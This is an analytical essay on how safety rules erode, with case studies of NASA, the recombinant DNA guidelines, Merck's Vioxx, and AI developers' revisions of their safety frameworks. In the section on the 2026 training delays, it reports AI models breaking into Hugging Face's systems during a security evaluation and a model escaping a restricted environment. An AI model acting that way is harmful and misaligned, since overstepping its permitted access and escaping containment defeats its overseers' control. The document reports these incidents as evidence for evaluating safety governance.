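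### What it takes to refuse approval

An engineer needs more than a formal right to object. At the review after the October 2002 foam loss, NASA's safety chief questioned the case for flying. The review group changed its label for the foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" and approved the launch. A veto would have strengthened his position, especially if managers had needed to prove to him that the foam was harmless.

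A safety engineer who can stop work also needs money for her own tests. Shuttle safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not do detailed analyses of their own, so they usually had less information than the people they dealt with. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board tested how the wing's leading edge withstood foam strikes. It thought safety experts in a stronger safety culture would have had the authority to run such tests before the accident.

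A safety engineer's career must not depend on the people she checks. NASA's shuttle programme bought safety services from the agency's space centres, so it was in effect paying its own inspectors. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. A similar conflict arises when manufacturers' employees certify their own company's products, as at Boeing, or when AI developers host outside evaluators. In the Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, the director serves at least eight years, which makes it harder to replace a director for an unwelcome decision.

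Adding approvals is not enough, because each reviewer may rely on the others to find the problem. NASA's flight reviews required many signatures, and the board thought this left nobody truly accountable. The safety engineer's role can also shrink while its title stays the same. NASA cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half and left contractors to check more of their own work. Engineers who lose the power to stop work may still warn outsiders, but they then need legal protection.

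An engineer with no responsibility for cost might refuse approval too often. SUBSAFE limits this danger by covering only flooding and recovery, and its technical authorities can approve exceptions if they judge the risk acceptable. There is some evidence that independent checks are worth their cost. The Columbia board reported that rockets checked for the US Air Force by the Aerospace Corporation, an independent nonprofit, failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and missions may have differed in other ways, so the checks may not account for the whole gap.

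Making engineers independent of a programme manager does not protect them from the head of the organisation. In 1994 Daniel Goldin, then head of NASA, dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". A technical authority could have stopped his managers from waiving a requirement, but Goldin could have cut the authority's budget too.

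## Changing safety rules in biotechnology and medicine

Organisations sometimes learn that a hazard is smaller than they feared, and then a weaker rule can be the right one. NASA's managers wrongly thought experience had shown that the shuttle could survive falling foam. In the late 1970s many American scientists said they had learned that genetic engineering was less dangerous than they had feared, while critics said that regulators were yielding to business. Merck later went on reassuring doctors about its painkiller Vioxx as evidence of the drug's danger grew.

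### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In a typical early experiment, they inserted a gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene each time it divided. Bacteria altered this way might make human insulin, but they might also spread resistance to antibiotics, produce toxins or carry genes from tumour viruses into people's intestines.

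In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed this moratorium. About 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that fears of danger had prompted the meeting, but the scientists there were mainly excited about the research. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions.

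The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the guidelines banned some experiments and required two kinds of containment for the rest. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some tasks, and P3 kept air flowing into the laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level allowed K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and the higher levels called for versions that sunlight or bile would kill.

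In December 1978, NIH lowered the containment level for most recombinant DNA experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It then amended the guidelines about every three months. By August 1982, it had exempted many more experiments and required advance approval for fewer, but the remaining rules still applied to every institution that received NIH funding.

### Patents, Genentech and the race for insulin

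Stanford applied for a patent on the basic gene-cloning technique in November 1974, four months after its named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the call for a moratorium. Cohen later said Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, finds little evidence that the patent controlled how anyone used the technique. In April 1976, before the guidelines appeared, Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with the technique. Wall Street was soon inviting molecular biologists to give briefings, according to Park and Thacher (1977) in *Dealing With Experts*.

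The guidelines hindered some of these plans. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) describes a company that hoped to work with mammalian DNA and with the microbes that produce antibiotics, but needed P4 facilities that did not yet exist.

Competition also tempted people to ignore the rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, mistakenly thinking it was cleared for use. His colleagues discovered the breach on February 4, but the laboratory kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Carrying on after February 4 looks like erosion on a small scale,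 because the scientists skipped a safety check to save time, without new evidence that it was unnecessary.

Genentech found a legal way around the rules. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he hired chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The strict rules guarded against unknown viruses in natural DNA and did not cover an artificial gene. By September 1978, Genentech and its partners had bacteria making human insulin. The company avoided an expensive precaution, but it probably also removed much of the hazard, since the chemists knew exactly what was in the gene. Genentech listed its shares at $35 in October 1980, before it had a drug on sale, and the price reached $88 within an hour.

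The national rules on recombinant DNA never bound private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber. In January 1980, NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees, and some had asked NIH to review plans for large-scale production. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in two patients without permission in 1980, NIH could punish him through his grants, but it could not do the same to a company that took no public money. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other places passed their own rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there.

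### Did interests or evidence relax the rules?

Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controls were relaxed before anyone had resolved the technical problems. She attributes this to "the exertion of social interests", including those of governments, large corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists themselves.

Several facts support her. The scientists who had most to gain from the research defined the problem, and at Asilomar they excluded military uses and human genetic engineering from the discussion. Drug companies sought changes to the guidelines within months of their publication. In Britain, where laboratory workers' trade unions sat on the advisory committee, policy differed from American policy until about 1978, then moved closer to it as worries about international competition grew.

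Wright also objects to how scientists tested the risk. Grist reports her account of a planning meeting where, according to the transcript, one participant admitted that tests with known pathogens would make more scientific sense but take the group in the wrong political direction. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and added that they had to consider both. Tests with a weakened microbe could show only that the weakened microbe was safe, and finding out whether foreign DNA could make a dangerous microbe worse required testing a dangerous one.

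Scientists who defended the relaxation pointed to four kinds of evidence:

- In June 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.
- Biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells edit out and bacteria generally cannot. A bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene by accident was therefore unlikely to make the animal's protein.
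- Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, tested DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. When they injected it into mice, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at starting an infection than the whole virus. Animals that ate it did not become infected.
- By 1978 researchers had completed more than 250 studies without a known accident.

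The clean record was the weakest of these at the time. If each study had carried a 1.2% chance of a noticeable accident, all 250 would have passed without one only about 5% of the time:

0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

The record therefore suggested that frequent accidents were unlikely, but it could not rule out a risk of one in a thousand. The scientists had also worked under strict containment, so the record did not show what would happen without it.

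The Falmouth conclusion was much stronger, but it applied only to *E. coli* K-12, not to every microbe a company might want to use. The discovery about interrupted genes gave no reassurance about artificial genes, because chemists designed those to work in bacteria. The virus study tested DNA on its own, while Wright says weakened bacteria in the tests caused tumours in some animals. The study was also published three months after the first big relaxation of the rules, and NIH did not adopt its formal plan for assessing the risks until September 1979. When its advisers voted that month to exempt most work with K-12, the director of NIH received a complaint by letter that many of the questions raised at Falmouth were still unanswered.

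The director, Donald Fredrickson, gave companies and scientists only some of what they wanted. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) notes that the rules were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978, well over a year after Falmouth. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, writes in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that some of Asilomar's organisers later wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee and kept the rules mandatory, but relaxed them further. The 1978 revision also gave outsiders more influence by requiring at least six of the committee's 25 voting members to have expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health.

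NIH loosened containment in a way that relieved a commercial cost, so whether this was erosion depends on the evidence. For most work with K-12, the evidence was good enough to call the change learning. Interests probably affected how quickly NIH acted on that evidence and which experiments it funded, but that does not make the Falmouth experts wrong. NIH had less evidence about other microbes and large-scale production, and some of those changes may have been erosion.

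Later experience supports the scientists. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that researchers had carried out millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. This is strong evidence that the lighter rules were safe enough, but NIH did not have it in 1978.

The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025 revived a different complaint, about who had made the decisions. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. Yi concludes that the moratorium failed to address emerging commercial motives. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, is more appreciative and tells readers who use insulin to be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar. The three views are compatible, because a decision can turn out to be safe even if too few people had a say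 in it.

NIH kept better records than most organisations that loosen a rule. Its 136-page proposal in 1978 explained the changes and why it had rejected others. NIH sent the proposal to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The records would have been more useful if they had listed, for each relaxed rule, which microbes scientists had tested and which they had only reasoned about. NIH could also have stated before each experiment what result would make it keep the rule. It could have published the financial interests of everyone who advised it, since few people at Asilomar had known about Stanford's patent application.

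### Merck's creed and the VIGOR trial

Merck had a long-standing reputation for putting patients first. George W. Merck, who led the company for 25 years, said in 1950 that "medicine is for the people. It is not for the profits". He added that profits would follow if the company remembered this. The creed sometimes cost Merck money, as when it began giving away a treatment for river blindness in 1987. But the creed did not specify how much evidence of harm should trigger a warning, so managers had to decide that under pressure.

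Vioxx went on sale in 1999 as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen, which block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, while COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, so Vioxx blocked only COX-2. But COX-2 also helps the body make a substance that helps prevent blood clots, and COX-1 helps make one that promotes them. Blocking COX-2 alone could therefore make clots, and heart attacks, more likely.

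Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, who were followed for a median of nine months. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. If the drugs had been equally safe for the heart, chance would produce a split at least this uneven in only about one in 650 trials.

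The published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks because they happened after the cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. The journal's editors published an expression of concern in 2005. The academic authors replied that they had followed the trial's plan. Merck had given the full count to the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

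### How Merck explained the heart attacks

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, and Merck's pooled analysis of 23 trials, which Konstam and colleagues published in 2001, found no excess of heart attacks and similar events with Vioxx compared with placebo.

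But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks. Aspirin, the standard drug for preventing them, had prevented between about a quarter and a half in large trials. Many of the placebo trials were also short. Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, wrote in an internal email in March 2000 that the heart problems were "mechanism based as we worried it was". He later testified that further data had persuaded him naproxen was the explanation.

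In May 2001 a Merck press release claimed that Vioxx had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". In a warning letter that September, the FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible" in view of the VIGOR trial and accused Merck of playing down its results. Merck's sales representatives also carried a card that omitted VIGOR and used older trials to suggest that Vioxx patients were less likely to die than patients on other painkillers. Merck added the heart findings to the drug's label in April 2002, after long negotiations with the FDA.

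The answer came from a trial Merck ran to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. It gave 2,586 people either the drug or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx, which had brought in $2.5 billion the year before.

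### Harm, settlement and Merck's defence

Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the risks seen in trials to the number of people who had taken the drug, so the figure depends on how closely ordinary patients resembled those in the trials. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault. That was slightly less than two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. In 2011 Merck paid another $950 million and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

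Merck has a serious defence. It promptly reported the VIGOR results to the FDA, which left the drug on the market. The company paid for the trial that exposed the harm and voluntarily withdrew Vioxx within days of learning the result. It won most of the cases that reached a jury. A former judge hired by its board to investigate concluded in 2006 that executives had acted in good faith. In 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, which suggests that reasonable experts could still think its benefits outweighed its risks for some patients.

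Other researchers thought Merck should have acted sooner. Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in 2004 and concluded that the danger was apparent by the end of 2000. Merck rejected their analysis, which combined comparisons with placebo and with other painkillers. Psaty and Kronmal, who had worked as experts for people suing Merck, reported in 2008 that an internal analysis in April 2001 had found about three times the death rate on Vioxx in two trials of people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. The figures Merck sent to the FDA in July 2001 used a different method and showed a smaller gap. Merck denied hiding anything and said the deaths had no consistent cause.

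Merck's promotion of Vioxx meets the test for erosion, but its decision to keep selling the drug does not. In 2000 Merck had an arguable explanation for the VIGOR results, and the drug prevented bleeding ulcers, so keeping it on sale was not clearly a breach of the company's creed. By May 2001, however, Merck was telling doctors that Vioxx had a favourable heart record, despite an unexplained excess of heart attacks. This protected sales but left patients with less protection than an honest account of the uncertainty would have given them, even as new evidence pointed towards more danger. The promotion was erosion by reinterpretation, because Merck never withdrew its promise to put patients first but treated an untested theory about naproxen as enough to satisfy it.

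A dated memorandum from March 2000 would have made this easier to judge. It could have set out both explanations for the heart attacks, how likely Merck's scientists thought each was, which trial would settle the question and by when, and what to tell doctors in the meantime. If Scolnick changed his mind because of new data, it could have recorded which data. Merck could also have published every heart attack and death in its trials, including those after a cut-off date, so outsiders could repeat the analysis. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless researchers register it before enrolling patients. This makes a missing trial easier to notice but does not reveal what a company's own scientists concluded from the results.

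## How AI developers have revised their safety frameworks

AI developers' published safety frameworks are more specific than Merck's creed about when the company must act, and comparing successive versions shows which promises have changed. But OpenAI made one of the industry's best-known promises in an announcement instead of a framework, and never had to edit it.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

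In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. This is part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

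The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and none of what it acquired later. If the company's capacity doubled every year, the pledged amount would equal 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI had also published no yearly schedule, so in 2024 it could still say that most of the four years remained. But once the team was gone, outsiders could not tell which research counted towards the 20%.

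### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models whose dangerous abilities reach "High" or "Critical" levels. Version 2, published in April 2025, added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

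The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose criminals would carry out 10 serious cyberattacks a year without help from AI, and 30 if one capable model were available without safeguards. If no rival has released an unguarded model, OpenAI prevents 20 attacks a year by guarding its own. Once a rival releases one, most of those attacks will happen anyway, and OpenAI might prevent only two or three. This holds only if the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's and as easy to use. If it were weaker, criminals might carry out 15 attacks a year with it, and OpenAI's safeguards would still prevent another 15.

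Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little risk, even as the total risk grew.

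In principle, such a clause could also encourage restraint, as the threat of retaliation does in the two-firm example. A developer has less to gain from dropping its safeguards if it knows OpenAI may do the same. But this works only if the developer expects to lose customers when OpenAI responds. The clause would not deter a developer that gives its models away, or one that is far behind and has few customers to lose.

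### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

A **unilateral pause commitment** is a promise to stop training or releasing a model when safeguards are inadequate, whatever rivals do. Anthropic made one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build larger models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

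Anthropic weakened this promise in stages. Under version 2.0 of its policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it lacked the safeguards a model required. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve simpler or faster measures, provided these gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower pause. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would stop training it until that protection was in place.

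Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that promise too. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The new version also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the company could not keep them secure.

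Anthropic explained the main change openly and at length. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable" in current conditions, and it separately set out what it thinks the whole industry should do about risks that no company can control alone. It also added a risk report, due every three to six months.

Some smaller changes were much harder to find. Anthropic had promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, but it dropped this promise from the new version without saying so in its account. It had also required a full assessment when a model became notably better on risk-related tests, which it defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic described the new schedule of reports in its account but did not mention that it had removed the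 fourfold trigger.

### How Zhu counted the changes

*Silent Revision* measures how often AI developers make **silent revisions**, which are material changes to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

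Each commitment in an earlier version had either stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu also recorded any commitment that was new. For each material change, the study then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

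- The change was *announced* if the reader would learn both. Meta's change log states that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- It was *partially announced* if the account pointed to the right group of commitments but not to the direction of the change. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, and its log mentions only "adjusting" the timing.
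- It was *silent* if the account did not point to it at all. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentions this.

The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats partial announcements as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

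lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework made 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. About 67% of the changes were therefore not fully announced, including the 31% that were not announced at all. Across the eight pairs of versions for which the developer published an account of the changes, 252 of 392 material changes (about 64%) were not fully announced, including 118 (about 30%) that were not announced at all.

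| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
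| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere 75% of the time. On the strict measure, which counts a change as silent unless the developer made its direction clear, 70% of these weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, which only requires the developer to mention the general area of the commitment, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent.

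Zhu considers two explanations for the unreported changes. The first, drawn from Diane Vaughan's work on NASA, is that people who write a change log describe the themes they had in mind and overlook smaller edits made under each theme. This would explain why so much goes unreported, but not why changes that weaken the rules go unreported more often. The second is that organisations tend to describe the rules they add and say less about those they relax. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide a change, since the people who write a log may simply be enthusiastic about the new rules.

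### How far to trust the count

The figure of 75% leaves out 173 commitments that developers added as the frameworks became longer. If these count as improvements, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Of the roughly 536 commitments in the earlier versions, developers weakened, removed or moved about 43%, strengthened about 14% and left the rest materially unchanged.

The study also gives every commitment equal weight. Microsoft's longer interval between discussions counts as one weakening, and so does the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment. If a developer made ten trivial commitments stricter and dropped the only important one, the totals would show ten strengthenings and one weakening. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect but weakened it in another. Excluding these mixed cases reduces the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

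Anthropic's AI model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest, and later re-examined 249 entries where repeat runs of the model disagreed with the earlier decisions. No other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models each coded a sample of 50 entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The models agreed with Zhu much more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker.

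This checking lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because many changes that Zhu had first called silent turned out to be vaguely mentioned in the developer's account. The strict rate is therefore more robust. A Claude model also helped judge Anthropic, the company that made it, although Anthropic's results are not unusually favourable.

Anthropic has published a "redline", a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu counts these five revisions as having no silent changes and leaves them out of the totals, so the 64% covers only revisions without a redline. Zhu did trace the changes in one of the five, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but the summaries published with it did not fully identify two of them.

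No comparable study exists for the rules of airlines or drug companies, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high. The study also covers only published text, so its figures would be the same even if Leike's team had lost all its computing power.

### Scores for frameworks and pledges

Stelling and colleagues scored how much twelve of the frameworks promised, using 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Developers could have promised much more using existing practices, since a company that copied the best one on every criterion would have scored 54%.

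Many of the promises also left the decision to the company, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps like a pause. It is much harder for a regulator to prove that a developer failed to consider something than that a plant missed a monthly inspection. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scored documents predate Anthropic's version 3.0, and the benchmark is demanding for an industry that has written such rules for only a few years.

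Other researchers have checked whether companies did what they promised. In 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments, which 16 companies eventually made, covering areas such as security, outside testing and research into risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

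A company gets no credit under this method for promises it keeps privately. That matters most for security, because a developer has good reason not to reveal how it protects its models from theft. The low scores show that the public could not confirm these promises, and some companies may have had better security than they disclosed. Rankings also depend heavily on which promises a study includes. OpenAI came first, but the eight promises did not include the pledge of computing power.

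### The training delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily delayed their most valuable products in 2026, which they would not have done if they were simply dropping every precaution that hurt their business.

OpenAI announced its delay on August 18. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Separately, early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses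 major AI training run over cyber risks*. The company also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, according to the Chinese news report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). The system was meant to flag suspicious activity within 30 minutes. The company was also under pressure to grow. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic.

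Sceptics quoted in the same report pointed out that outsiders cannot tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly. But the break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI an obvious safety reason to act, so the delay looks like the kind of response to new evidence of danger that a framework is supposed to produce. OpenAI paused training again in September, after another model escaped from a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

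On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

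Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model before using that model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

A six-week delay can be expensive. Anthropic had told investors that by the end of July its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost the company roughly $750 million in revenue. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since nobody outside the company knows what the model will be worth.

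The company's shares rose 15.86% that day to $106.45, adding about $190 billion to its market value, according to the South Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Some investors may have thought a safer company would be worth more, or that a leader could wait without falling behind. But they had other reasons to buy. The shares had recently fallen below their offer price, technology shares were rising, and Anthropic had reportedly found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The shares had also risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

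The rise in the share price is still evidence against the simple view that shareholders force companies to drop safety measures. It shows that a short delay did not ruin the share price in one case, but it is weaker evidence about a delay of a year, or one that lets a competitor take the lead.

In November, Anthropic was in one respect stricter than its policy required. It delayed training unilaterally, nine months after giving up most of its promise to do so. But it chose the length of the delay and the standard it had to meet, and it can resume whenever it is satisfied. The older rule would have required it to keep the model on hold until specified protections were in place. Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise is also unilateral, but it depends on the company's own belief.

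### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

Anthropic had been defending its record for weeks before the delay. In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, criticised the company. Amodei replied with a defence of its "race to the top" strategy, citing decisions that had restrained its business. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons and had turned away companies controlled from China.

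These examples count against the claim that Anthropic never gives up revenue for its principles. Holding back Mythos is the more relevant example because it delayed a product to reduce a danger from the product itself. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers may also reduce risk, but it fits Amodei's wider aim of keeping authoritarian states from leading in AI. Neither decision shows whether Anthropic would keep a promise it had come to regret, because it was free to decide otherwise in both cases.

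The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still thinks that culture is inadequate. In his view, people's opinions of Anthropic depend largely on how hard they think the safety problem is. If careful engineering by people who care about safety can solve it, Anthropic needs to fix some of its operations but could plausibly succeed. If the problem is much harder, being more careful than its rivals may not be enough.

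Other critics have gone further. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that some safety researchers who broke with the company think it has pushed the industry closer to using AI to build ever more capable successors. Their complaint is partly about the pace of development, which a company can increase without violating the wording of its framework.

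### Which changes were erosion?

A change is erosion if it reduced protection, no new evidence justified the reduction, and it relieved a commercial cost. OpenAI's pledge of computing power meets all three conditions if Fortune's reporting is right. According to that reporting, the research got less than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI published no finding that the research needed less, and it could use the withheld chips for products. This would be erosion by starvation, because OpenAI withheld resources without changing the wording of the pledge. Its best defence is that it continued alignment research in other teams, which it could support by publishing how much of the 2023 computing power that research has used.

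The clause about careless rivals is harder to classify. OpenAI loosened its promise, because a safeguard that once applied regardless of rivals now has an exception. But the exception is narrow, and the company has to establish that the risk has changed before using it. If OpenAI follows its own conditions, it will lower a safeguard only when new evidence shows that the safeguard achieves little, which would not be erosion. Lowering one because a rival is winning customers would be erosion. OpenAI could give its evidence in the public acknowledgement it promised, including a comparison of what its model and the rival's can do.

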